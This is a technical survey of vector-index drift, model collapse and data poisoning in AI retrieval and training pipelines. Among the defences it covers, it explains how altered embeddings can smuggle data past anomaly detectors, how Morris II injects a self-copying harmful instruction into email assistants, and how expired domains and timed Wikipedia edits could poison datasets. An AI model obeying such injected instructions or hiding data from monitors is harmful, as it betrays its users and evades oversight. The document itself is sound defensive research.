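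In one upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, the old encoder had a Recall@10 of 83.4% and the new one 88.1%, so the old encoder already achieved 94.7% of the new one's recall. A Procrustes mapping achieved only 46.8% of the new encoder's recall, and the best of five types of mapping achieved 64%. Deploying any of these mappings would have given much worse search results than postponing the upgrade.

Across 12 upgrades, the old encoder achieved between 91.9% and 99.2% of the new one's recall, so even a mapping that keeps 95% of the new encoder's recall can have lower recall than the old encoder. Mappings beat the old encoder for only one pair, the small and large versions of Qwen3-Embedding. The improvement was at most 0.44 percentage points, and the team had decided in advance to ignore differences below 0.5 points.

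The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they use different baselines. Vejendla compares a mapping with the new encoder, while Zhao and colleagues compare it with the old system left unchanged. A mapping can come close to the new encoder and still do worse than the old one. For one pair of encoders for program code, a mapping reached 98.0% of the new encoder's recall, which is within the range reported in *Drift-Adapter*, but the old encoder reached 99.9%.

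This does not explain why a rotation kept 95–97% of the recall in Vejendla's three main text tests but a median of 60% in the migration study. Vejendla used documents as queries and trained the mappings on documents from the same collection, so the queries closely resembled the training data. The migration study used questions that people had typed into a search engine. This difference may explain part of the gap, but the migration study's mappings still failed when the team trained them on questions as well.

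The definition of a correct result does not settle the matter either. In ten text upgrades, Zhao and colleagues found that between 11% and 29% of the new encoder's top ten results were missing even from the old system's top fifty. A mapped query seems unlikely to find 95–99% of those results in the old index's top ten, unless Vejendla's data was much easier. Neither paper repeats the other's test, so engineers considering a mapping should first compare it with the old encoder on their own index.

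Even a successful mapping only postpones re-encoding, because the old index can't be retired until every document has an embedding from the new encoder. Another method, window re-ranking, spreads this work out. The old index returns perhaps 50 documents for a query, and the system encodes any that lack a new embedding, then ranks the whole set with the new encoder. Meanwhile, a background process encodes the rest of the collection.

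In the MiniLM upgrade, this method came within 0.23 percentage points of the new encoder's recall after re-encoding 26.4% of the passages. The share can be estimated in advance. If each of the 6,980 queries drew 50 passages at random from the million, together they would touch

1 – (1 – 50/1,000,000)^6,980 ≈ 29.5%

of the collection. The real figure was 25–27% because popular passages came up for many queries. With the same queries and all 8.8 million passages, it fell to about 4%. The drawback is a delay for the user, since encoding 50 documents took between 31 and 187 milliseconds, depending on the encoder.

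### Changed documents and new vocabulary

*Which Code Changes Need Re-embedding?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by the same team as the migration study, measures drift in program code while the encoder stays the same. Its benchmark, CIPBench, follows 2,366 functions through 8,936 real updates in ten open-source projects. The queries are the text of bug reports and feature requests, and the correct results are the functions that developers changed in response.

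The team measured how far each function's embedding moved as 1 – cos(*first*, *last*), which is 0 if the embedding ended where it started. In one project, cobra, the median was 0.002 for functions with only minor edits such as comments, 0.044 when developers had changed the body of the function, and 0.144 when they had changed its name line, inputs or outputs. But in another project, the embeddings of 28 of the 43 functions in the last category ended where they started, because developers had later reversed the edits.

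How far a function's embedding moved only partly determined whether search results changed. If the tenth and eleventh results score 0.801 and 0.800, a tiny movement can swap them, but an embedding far from every query can move a long way without changing any results. Among functions whose embeddings had moved more than the project's median and that already appeared in the results of at least three queries, updating the embedding changed which correct functions the search found in 23–56% of cases. Among functions whose embeddings had moved less and that appeared in no results, updating the embedding never changed which correct functions were found in six projects, and did so in 12% of cases in a seventh.

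Small edits can also add up. One query in the flask project had a recall of 100% until the fourth edit to the relevant function, when it dropped to zero. The function's embedding had moved 0.177 in total, but no single edit had moved it more than 0.112, so a rule that re-encoded functions only after a single edit moved their embeddings by 0.15 would not have been triggered. Two other functions' embeddings moved just 0.055 and 0.019 in a single edit, and recall for the related queries fell by half. Drops this severe affected only three of the project's 128 queries.

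In CIPBench, when only a random 30% of the changed functions were re-encoded, an average of 7.3% of queries lost at least a tenth of their recall compared with re-encoding everything. Choosing the functions with the most substantial past edits instead reduced this to 4.0%. A safer way to reduce the work is to compare hashes and skip any function whose text is identical to the indexed version, as happens when an edit is reverted. This saved up to 49% of the encoding work in one project without affecting search results.

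These figures may not carry over to ordinary prose. In a company manual, changing "may" to "may not" reverses a rule but might barely change the embedding. Retrieval would still work, but if the index also stores the old text, the language model would receive the old rule. Queries can also change, for example when customers adopt a product nickname that appears in none of the documents. Re-encoding the documents would not help much, and the company would need to add the nickname to them or use an encoder that recognises it.

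### Changed splitting and index settings

The way a pipeline splits a document affects each chunk's embedding. Suppose a new setting combines the refund policy at (0.8, 0.6) with the parking notice at (0, 1), which used to be a separate chunk. If the encoder simply averaged the two, the combined chunk would point towards (0.45, 0.89), and the score for a refund query would fall from 0.8 to 0.45. Smaller chunks can separate a rule from its exceptions. A chunk that states the 30-day limit may match the query well, while the next chunk, which excludes sale items, may not reach the model. None of these studies measures how much a change in splitting affects recall.

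There is a little more evidence on index settings. As a control, the migration study rebuilt an approximate index with the same encoder and a different random seed. Recall did not change, so rebuilding an index does not necessarily cause drift. Heavy compression is more of a concern. In *VectorSmuggle*, Wanger (2026) compressed 500 artificial vectors of 128 numbers to 8 bytes each, and the reconstructed vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.76 to the originals. Each vector was still its own nearest neighbour, but this is an easier test than a real query, which has to distinguish between many similar documents.

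### How to detect drift

The simplest check measures the distance between the average embedding, or centroid, of a fixed baseline batch and that of a recent batch. Monitoring queries this way will probably detect a new encoder that moves them to different coordinates, but monitoring only stored documents will miss the upgrade because their embeddings have not changed.

Comparing averages can also miss a large change. Suppose half the embeddings in the baseline are at (1, 0) and half at (–1, 0), while the new ones are split evenly between (0, 1) and (0, –1). Both centroids are (0, 0), so the check detects no shift even though no new embedding is close to an old one.

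Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this problem by comparing individual embeddings. It uses a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that is 1 when two embeddings are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average *k* within the baseline + average *k* within the new batch – 2 × average *k* between the batches

With the common choice *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(–|*x* – *y*|²/2), the batches above give 0.568 + 0.568 – 2 × 0.368 = 0.40. Two identical distributions would give 0.

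MMD is much less sensitive when few documents change, because MMD² is proportional to *f*², where *f* is the fraction of embeddings that move. If one document in a thousand moves, MMD² is a millionth of what it would be if every document moved in the same way, and random variation between samples would normally hide the change.

*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes a coarser method that the monitoring company Fiddler AI had used in its product for 18 months. It divides the baseline embeddings into clusters, assigns each new embedding to the nearest cluster and compares each cluster's share of the new embeddings with its share of the baseline. This clearly shows a change of topic but not movement inside a cluster. In the paper's tests, using more than 6 to 10 clusters did little to improve sensitivity.

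These methods all detect changes in the data, but none measures whether search has become worse. A shop's queries shift every December, for example, but its index may still handle them well. The baseline also has to stay fixed, because gradual drift goes undetected if the baseline moves with it.

Running a fixed set of test queries is a more direct check. It tests the search results themselves, so it can detect damage from a new encoder, a new way of splitting documents or new index settings. Engineers write perhaps 100 questions, record which documents should answer each one, and measure Recall@10 regularly. The system must encode the questions again each time, since reusing saved query embeddings would hide an encoder upgrade.

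A fixed list of test questions can miss damage that affects few queries. If a change damages 2.3% of all queries, as in the severe flask cases, 100 randomly chosen questions have a 90% chance of including at least one of them (1 – 0.977¹⁰⁰). If it damages 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. The list also omits any subject or expression that users adopted after the engineers wrote it, so someone has to add new questions and keep the old ones for comparison.

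### Versioned indexes and full rebuilds

Engineers can prevent most encoder mismatches by storing the encoder's version, the splitting settings and a hash of the text with each embedding. The application can then refuse to compare a query with embeddings from a different encoder, and it can use the hash to find documents that have changed since the pipeline encoded them. This metadata protects against accidents, but an attacker with write access could change it along with the embedding.

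The most reliable repair after an encoder change is a full rebuild. The migration study describes the usual procedure, called a blue–green rebuild. Engineers re-encode all the documents with the new encoder and store the results in a second index while the old index continues to serve users. They test the new index, switch users over and then retire the old index. Until then, the company pays for storage and updates in both.

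The compute needed to re-encode a collection depends mainly on its size. Vejendla roughly estimates 2 to 4 GPU-days for 100 million items and 3 to 6 GPU-weeks for a billion. If tests show that the new encoder is hardly better than the old one, Zhao and colleagues suggest either a plain rebuild or skipping the upgrade.

Rebuilding from the original documents also removes any deliberate changes to the embeddings, provided that nobody has tampered with the documents or the pipeline. It does not remove an outdated price list or a false refund policy, because the new encoder will encode them again.

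### Data hidden in embeddings

The attack in Wanger's preprint hides data in an index's embeddings. It is designed to leave search results almost unchanged, because users would probably notice if they were ruined. In the scenario, an employee can add embeddings to the index and read its backups, but a data-loss scanner prevents them from taking confidential documents out of the company. They make small changes to the embeddings to hide data in them, then recover it from a backup. The scanner does not interpret the numbers in a vector. According to vendors' documentation, none of seven common vector stores checks by default whether someone has altered an embedding.

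Wanger tested whether two standard anomaly detectors could find the altered embeddings. Wanger trained the detectors on 27 clean examples, then used them to score 41 others with and without alterations. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a random altered embedding as more anomalous than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

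| Alteration | Cosine similarity to the original | AUC, isolation forest | AUC, one-class support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight rotation | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Slight change of length | 1.000 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Faint noise | 0.964 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Moderate noise | 0.874 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Same offset added to every embedding | 0.527 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strong noise | 0.336 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

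The isolation forest had an AUC of 0.86, but with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it found only 39% of the embeddings with moderate noise.

Test queries did little to detect the subtler alterations. Wanger ran 204 reworded questions and checked how often the right document came first. The figure was 82.8% for the clean index and the same after a slight rotation. Moderate noise lowered it to 80.4%, a difference of about five questions, which could pass for ordinary variation. The fixed offset lowered it to 74.5%.

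Slight rotations also escaped detection with four other encoders and on two public collections of more than 10,000 chunks each. Wanger attributes this to rotation preserving the distances between embeddings. But these rotations barely changed the embeddings, and larger ones that carried more data were detectable on real text. At 256 bytes per embedding, the better detector's AUC was between 0.86 and 0.92, and at 512 bytes it was 1.00. The detector had learned where clean embeddings lie, and a large rotation moves them elsewhere without changing the distances between them.

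A skilled attacker may be able to avoid the detectors. When Wanger used knowledge of a detector to choose the alterations, the altered embeddings looked more normal than the clean ones. This test did not show that such embeddings could also carry hidden data.

*VectorSmuggle* is laboratory evidence of a way to steal data. It does not show that attackers cause vector drift, and none of these papers documents an attacker doing so in a live system. Such attacks may have happened without being recognized, because a sabotaged index could look much like a botched upgrade. Still, an engineer who sees search suddenly get worse should first check for recent changes to the encoder, the documents and the settings.

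### Signing embeddings with VectorPin

Wanger proposes VectorPin, a defence that attaches a digital signature to each embedding. The signature covers a hash of the source text, a hash of the embedding, the name of the encoder and the time of signing. A program that reads the embedding recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. The check exposes even the slight rotations that the detectors missed, because it does not depend on whether an embedding looks unusual.

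VectorPin could also help with accidental drift. Its check gives separate warnings for an altered embedding, a changed source text and an unexpected encoder. It would therefore expose an embedding left over from an old encoder or an earlier version of a document, provided the application supplies the current text and encoder name for comparison. A valid signature by itself shows only that the embedding matched its source when the pipeline signed it.

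The scheme does not check whether the source text is true, and anyone with the signing key can approve an altered embedding. This second limit matters in the attack that Wanger describes, because the employee can already write to the ingestion pipeline. If they can alter an embedding before the pipeline signs it, the signature will be valid. To prevent this, the company would need to sign each embedding as soon as the encoder produces it, in a part of the system that the employee cannot change.

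## Experiments on ingestion loops and gradual change

A digital signature can show that an embedding matches its source text, but not whether the system wrote that text itself. For example, a company's assistant might draft a help page that the ingestion pipeline later indexes as a source for the assistant's answers. This is an ingestion loop, in which a system's outputs, or content they influenced, return as its input. Over many rounds the system can change a great deal, even if every new page looks normal. An attacker can exploit this by changing the data in steps too small to notice.

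### Model collapse

A loop can form when developers train models on web text that earlier models wrote. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of the possible result, called model collapse. Models trained this way first lose rare cases, and after enough generations their output has little in common with the original data.

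The main cause is sampling. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and the next model trains on 1,000 documents that the current model wrote. Even if the current model reproduces every frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of the new documents mentions the disease. The next model then can't learn about it, and neither can its successors. Models also add errors because they may be too simple to represent the data or training may not find the best weights.

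A normal distribution is the easiest case to calculate. A program fits the distribution to *n* numbers, draws *n* new numbers from the result, fits the distribution to those, and so on. The simplest estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. This is slightly too small on average, because the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. After *t* rounds,

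expected variance = (1 – 1/*n*)^*t* × original variance

With *n* = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds.

Dividing by *n* – 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias in the variance estimate and keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1. The average stays constant because a few runs have a very large variance. In the median run, about 36% of the variance is left after 100 rounds with the correction, and about 13% without it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) similarly concludes that biased estimates speed up collapse.

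Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then gave it each block of 64 tokens from the articles and had it write the next 64. Its output formed an artificial dataset the same size as the original, which they used to fine-tune the next generation. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

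The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles, and training on generated text raised this by 20 to 28 points. When the team gave a late-generation model a passage about medieval church towers, it continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. The team also doubled the number of passes through the data in this version, so the original data may not be the only reason for the smaller drop.

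The team generated the text with beam search, which probably made the loss of variety worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuations, so it tends to leave out unusual text even before the next model trains.

### Whether keeping the original data prevents collapse

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that most earlier studies discarded the old data in each round of training, whereas new text on the web is usually added to the old. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. After each round, they used the latest model to generate a new dataset of the same size.

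When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on test stories rose over the rounds. When the researchers kept all the earlier stories and added the new ones, the error stayed the same or fell. The larger training set does not fully explain this, because the models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers enlarged the set equally but filled it with only the latest model's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original TinyStories, so the experiment tests the effect of keeping the first dataset, not the difference between human and AI writing.

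The average of a normal distribution shows why old data helps. Suppose each batch contains 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 1. If the program uses only the latest batch, every round adds an error with a variance of 1/100, and these errors accumulate. If it keeps all the batches, the batch from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so the variance it adds is 1/*i*² as large. After *t* rounds the total is

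(1/100) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Training data in round *i* | Standard deviation of the error after 100 rounds | With more rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers from the latest model | 1.00 | Grows without limit |
| 100 × *i* numbers from the latest model | 0.23 | Grows without limit, but slowly |
| All batches, including the original | 0.13 | Stays below 0.13 |

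Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression. In their experiments with a face-image generator, however, keeping the old data only slowed the damage. The error still rose slowly, and the generator stopped producing details such as glasses.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to contradict this only because they define collapse differently. They found, also for regression, that a training set with as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, by which they mean that larger training sets stop improving the model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean that error grows from one round to the next. Suppose a program estimates an average whose true value is 0, and 1% of its data comes from a faulty model whose average is 1. As the dataset grows, the estimate settles at 0.01 instead of 0. More of the same mixture will not remove this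 error, but the error also doesn't grow with each round.

Much of the dispute over model collapse is about definitions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight meanings of "model collapse" in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called the rise collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same chart as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

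Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. Two of them also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check their point about definitions. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) still found no generally accepted definition.

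Later work supports a moderate position. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on synthetic text does not necessarily make a large model worse. Most of the benefits came from rephrased web text, while textbook-style synthetic text often did harm. An ingestion loop involves repeated rounds, however, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes an unresolved disagreement over whether keeping old data prevents collapse in such loops or only delays it. If it only delays collapse, each round may need fresh real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also attributes collapse within a few generations to a shortage of fresh real data.

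A developer who keeps the original data and continues to collect human writing is therefore unlikely to end up with a model whose output is unrelated to the prompt. The loss of rare subjects is harder to rule out, because a model can lose what it learned about an uncommon disease while its average error hardly changes.

### AI-written text in search results

A loop through a search index works much faster than one through training because it does not require a new model. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, simulated a search-index loop using 200 questions from each of four question-answering collections. Five language models answered the questions, and the team added their answers to the collection before the next round.

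After ten rounds, human-written texts made up less than 10% of the top 50 results. The design guaranteed much of this decline, because the team added no human text. If every round added five AI texts per question, as the first did, each question had about 50 by the end, enough to fill the top 50.

On Natural Questions, the share of questions with a correct answer somewhere in the top five results fell by an average of 21.4% between the first round and the last, but the models answered about as many questions correctly as before. For some questions, the models' correct answers filled the top results, while for others their wrong answers pushed the correct texts down, so later rounds had little chance of fixing the mistake. A company that measured only the accuracy of answers would not notice these changes in the search results.

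In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) started with ten real web pages for each of 1,000 questions and added one AI-written page per round for 20 rounds. To imitate a content farm, they had a small GPT-5 model combine several of the real pages into an article written to rank well in search engines. They compared rankings from BM25, a standard word-matching formula, with rankings from a language model.

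| AI share of all pages | AI share of top ten, BM25 | AI share of top ten, language model | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

The AI-written pages were overrepresented in the top ten, but a good ranking system might also have preferred them, since an automated judge rated 67% of them as factually correct, compared with 52% of the real pages. They were still harmful because they contained no independent evidence, so eight pages that agree may all repeat an error from a single original.

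Yu and colleagues also tested pages with deliberately false names and numbers. At the two highest levels of contamination, these pages made up 19–24% of BM25's top ten results but less than 0.1% of the language model's. The answers rarely cited them, and accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, though chance could explain much of the drop. PoisonedRAG and its successors did far more damage because their planted texts targeted specific questions and answers.

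### Why search systems may prefer AI-written text

Researchers have language models rewrite human passages without changing the meaning, then put both versions in the same index. This separates a preference for AI writing from a preference for better content. In early experiments, encoders tended to rank the AI version higher. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributed this to the low perplexity of AI text, meaning that its wording is more predictable.

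Two studies from 2026 instead trace the preference to how developers train encoders for search. Developers commonly use MS MARCO, which pairs search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested the encoder Contriever before and after training on MS MARCO. The figures below are the share of queries for which a relevant passage of each kind came first.

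| Collection and training | Human version first | AI version first |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact, before MS MARCO | 27.7% | 22.7% |
| SciFact, after MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| Natural Questions, before MS MARCO | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Natural Questions, after MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger comparison of 13 encoders on 14 collections. The five encoders trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI-generated text on every collection, although some differences were not statistically significant. The other eight had mixed preferences.

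Huang and colleagues suggest that the training passages themselves cause the bias. Passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent and specific than other passages, and so does AI text. An encoder may therefore learn to treat a polished style as a sign of relevance. Predictable wording can account for only a small part of the bias, since the correlation between perplexity and an encoder's scores was at most 0.033 in magnitude. Xion and Nejdl also found that perplexity, measured with the encoders themselves, predicted relevance little better than chance.

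Encoders that Xion and Nejdl trained on AI-written passages developed a pronounced bias toward such text. If developers collect training examples from search results that AI text already dominates, the next encoder may rank it even higher. Keyword search is not a reliable alternative, because *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that its bias varies.

### Answers that converge

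AI-written sources can also make a model's answers less varied. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had models answer a question ten times per round, turned some of the answers into articles, and supplied those articles as sources in later rounds. One question asked for the best current streamers on the video site Twitch. At first, GPT-5.2 gave ten different answers. By the fifth round, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. When they repeated the simulation, different streamers survived, so the final list depended partly on chance.

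Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. A question that asked for a list counted as collapsed when all ten answers named the same items. A request for general advice, such as how to improve a personal brand, counted as collapsed when GPT-5.2 classified every sampled pair of answers as paraphrases. In the most realistic design, the new articles competed with the original pages in a search. With GPT-5.2 Chat, the share of list questions in collapse rose from 2% to 77%. The share for advice questions rose less, from 32% to 75%, because many of the answers already agreed at the start.

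A single article could have a large effect. When the researchers replaced one original source for each of 101 list questions, 22.8% of the questions collapsed, compared with 28.7% when they replaced every source. Models also cited their own articles disproportionately often, even after Druck and Smith controlled for quality. But GPT-5.2 supplied the quality scores, so the scores may reflect the same biases as the models under test.

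As in *Spiral of Silence*, no new human text entered the simulation, and real websites would probably slow the convergence. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, and some of the questions came from the company's own prompt-tracking tool. Still, answers did not collapse in control runs without the new articles, which is good evidence that the articles caused the collapse. Removing the articles should restore the variety of answers, whereas a collapsed model needs more training.

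### Slow poisoning and moving baselines

Some security systems learn what normal activity looks like and flag deviations from it. They have to update themselves because normal activity changes as a company grows. In 2009, Rubinstein and colleagues used a detector that had learned the normal traffic of a large network to show how an attacker can exploit these updates. In this method, often called a boiling-frog attack, the attacker adds a little junk traffic at first and more in each later period. The detector learns to treat the extra traffic as normal, so it may miss the real attack.

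Suppose an alarm sounds when a measurement moves more than 3 standard deviations from its baseline, and an attacker raises the measurement by 0.5 standard deviations a week. If the baseline is last week's value, the difference is always 0.5 and the alarm never sounds, although the measurement has moved by 10 standard deviations after 20 weeks. If the baseline stays at the original value, the alarm sounds in week 7, when the difference reaches 3.5.

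The attack is easiest if the attacker can shift the whole measurement, for instance by adding traffic to a network link. It is harder if the attacker controls only some of the records that the detector learns from, because honest records pull the average back. Suppose honest records stay at 0, the detector accepts anything up to 3 above last week's average *m*, and the attacker places a fraction *f* of the records at that limit. The new average is then

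*f* × (*m* + 3)

To raise the average by 0.5 every week, the attacker has to supply 17% of the records in week 1, 67% in week 10 and 80% in week 20. A detector that learns from many independent sources is therefore harder to shift than one for which an outsider can supply most of the data.

A fixed baseline catches the slow attack but causes false alarms when readings change for legitimate reasons. Suppose normal readings vary randomly around their average, and hiring more staff permanently raises that average by 2 standard deviations. The chance that an ordinary reading exceeds the old limit rises from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 6. Employees may start to ignore the alarm, or reset the baseline without checking why the readings changed. If an attacker caused part of the rise, the new baseline will include it.

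An organisation can use both baselines, since one detects sudden jumps and the other detects slow changes. Someone still has to decide whether a slow change is legitimate, for example by checking it against a record of new hires.

### Injected text that spreads between assistants

An ingestion loop can also connect several systems, because one assistant's output may be another's input. In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated in a laboratory an attack that spreads between email assistants this way, and called it Morris II after a 1988 computer worm. The attacker sends a message with a hidden instruction for the assistant to do something harmful and to copy the instruction into what it writes. If the assistant complies, its reply carries the instruction to the recipient's assistant, which may save the message and retrieve it later.

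Unlike in the memory poisoning described earlier, the attacker doesn't need to reach each victim separately. Later victims receive the text from a colleague's genuine account, so it passes sender checks and its source is harder to trace.

How widely the text spreads depends on how many other assistants each affected assistant affects on average. Suppose an assistant writes to ten people who also use assistants, 30% of those assistants later retrieve the message, and 20% of those follow the instruction and copy it intact. Each affected assistant then affects 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6 others, and the outbreak dies out after affecting an average of 2.5 assistants, including the first. If 40% follow and copy the instruction instead of 20%, the number rises to 1.2 and the outbreak can keep growing. A defence can therefore stop the spread without blocking every copy if it keeps the average below one.

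## Measurements on the open web and in deployed assistants

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers put the harmful data into the system themselves. News coverage often leaves this out. ExecutiveGov, for example, reports that attackers need only post 250 poisoned documents online to give a language model a backdoor. Other researchers have studied real datasets, websites and links to find out whether outsiders can get data into AI systems and whether anyone is trying to.

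### Buying a way into a training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of ten public image datasets an attacker could control by buying expired domains. These datasets contain web addresses and captions or labels, and each user downloads the images separately. The team looked up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, then checked whether a registrar was offering it for sale. The table shows five of the datasets.

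| Dataset | Release | Images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |

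An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. Even the new COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because it had taken nearly a year to collect and some of its domains had already expired.

The attacker can replace the images but not the captions, so the team tested whether replacing images alone could poison a model. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The model assigned the attacker's label to a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, the same number of images made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

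The attack also depends on people downloading the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To measure this, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with a "not found" error. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the URLs they controlled and at least half of its requests were for that dataset. They found more than 800 such downloads over six months. This is probably an undercount, because it misses anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses.

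The team found no evidence that an attacker had already used the method. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one in the CC-3M dataset, owned by a speculator who had replaced every image with an advertisement, and none in LAION-400M. But about 183 million of LAION-400M's images had changed by August 2022, and the team examined only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains that hosted them, so they could easily have missed an attack with 1,000 images.

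Poisoned models in public repositories are harder to count than replaced images. A repository can scan for model files containing code that runs when someone loads them, and count those. The same scan misses a model whose behaviour was altered by editing its weights, because weights are only numbers. Comparing a model with its original would expose a secretly edited copy, as in the PoisonGPT demonstration, but honestly fine-tuned models also differ from their originals. A low count of malicious files is therefore weak evidence that a repository contains few poisoned models.

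### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Carlini and colleagues also estimated how often a malicious edit would survive in the copies of Wikipedia that developers use for training. Wikipedia made a snapshot of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. The process took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker could predict when it would reach a particular article:

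predicted time = start of this snapshot + delay before the article was copied last time

If the process reached an article 5 hours and 10 minutes after the previous snapshot began, the attacker would expect about the same delay in the next snapshot. Most predictions were within roughly 30 minutes of the team's best estimate of the actual time, which was uncertain by about 30 minutes.

The attacker must edit the page shortly before the process copies it, so that volunteers don't have time to reverse the change. In 18 months of edits, about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. The team combined these delays with the errors in its predictions and estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the snapshot.

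This is the source of the earlier estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. The figure is the average chance that an edit survives into the snapshot, so an attacker who edited 1,000 articles could expect about 65 altered articles in it. To poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia, they would have to edit every article, and Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would stop them long before that. Getting even 250 altered articles into the snapshot would take about 3,850 edits within a day or so.

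A patient attacker with a few chosen targets might do better than 6.5%, because the team assumed a single attempt per article and counted an edit as too late whenever the timing was in doubt. Some smaller editions of Wikipedia are also easier targets because their snapshots are more predictable. Estimated success rates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of them were higher than the rate for English. The team made no edits, so nobody has tested these estimates in practice.

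### What dataset maintainers changed

After the team reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual 12M, published hashes of the original images. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most widely used program for downloading such datasets.

However, a strict hash check would have discarded 62% of the CC-3M images still online in 2023. The dataset had 3.3 million images in 2018, of which 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners probably resized or re-encoded most of the rest that were online for ordinary reasons. A developer who wants as much data as possible may therefore leave the check off. Three datasets that appeared after the team first published its findings did not include hashes.

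Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots. The researchers suggested copying the articles in random order, or waiting a day so that editors could reverse malicious changes, but their paper does not record that Wikimedia adopted either measure. Hashes and delays give little protection to general web crawls, which have no trusted curator or original version.

### The Pravda network and live search

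An organisation that wants to influence chatbots can also publish large amounts of material and wait for crawlers and search engines to find it. ExecutiveGov describes a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* study of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that made a coordinated attempt to get AI models to repeat Russian disinformation. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network.

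These citations are better evidence of an effect through live search than through training, because a chatbot that searches the web can cite a page published that morning but might repeat a claim it learned in training without citing a source.

Researchers can test whether a false claim comes from search results or from training by asking the same question with search on and off. If the claim appears only with search on, the search results are the likely cause. If it also appears with search off, the model probably learned it in training, though not necessarily from the Pravda network, because other websites and social media users may have repeated it.

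A citation also doesn't show that the chatbot repeated the source's claim, since it may cite a page to correct it. Audits therefore need to count repeated claims and citations separately. Their results also depend heavily on the questions. If a chatbot repeated a false claim in 30% of its answers on subjects that almost nobody except the network had written about, and in 2% when reliable reports were available, the overall rate would depend on how many questions of each kind the audit included.

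- If half the audit's questions are on neglected subjects, the chatbot repeats a false claim in 16% of its answers.
- If a tenth of them are, the figure is 4.8%.

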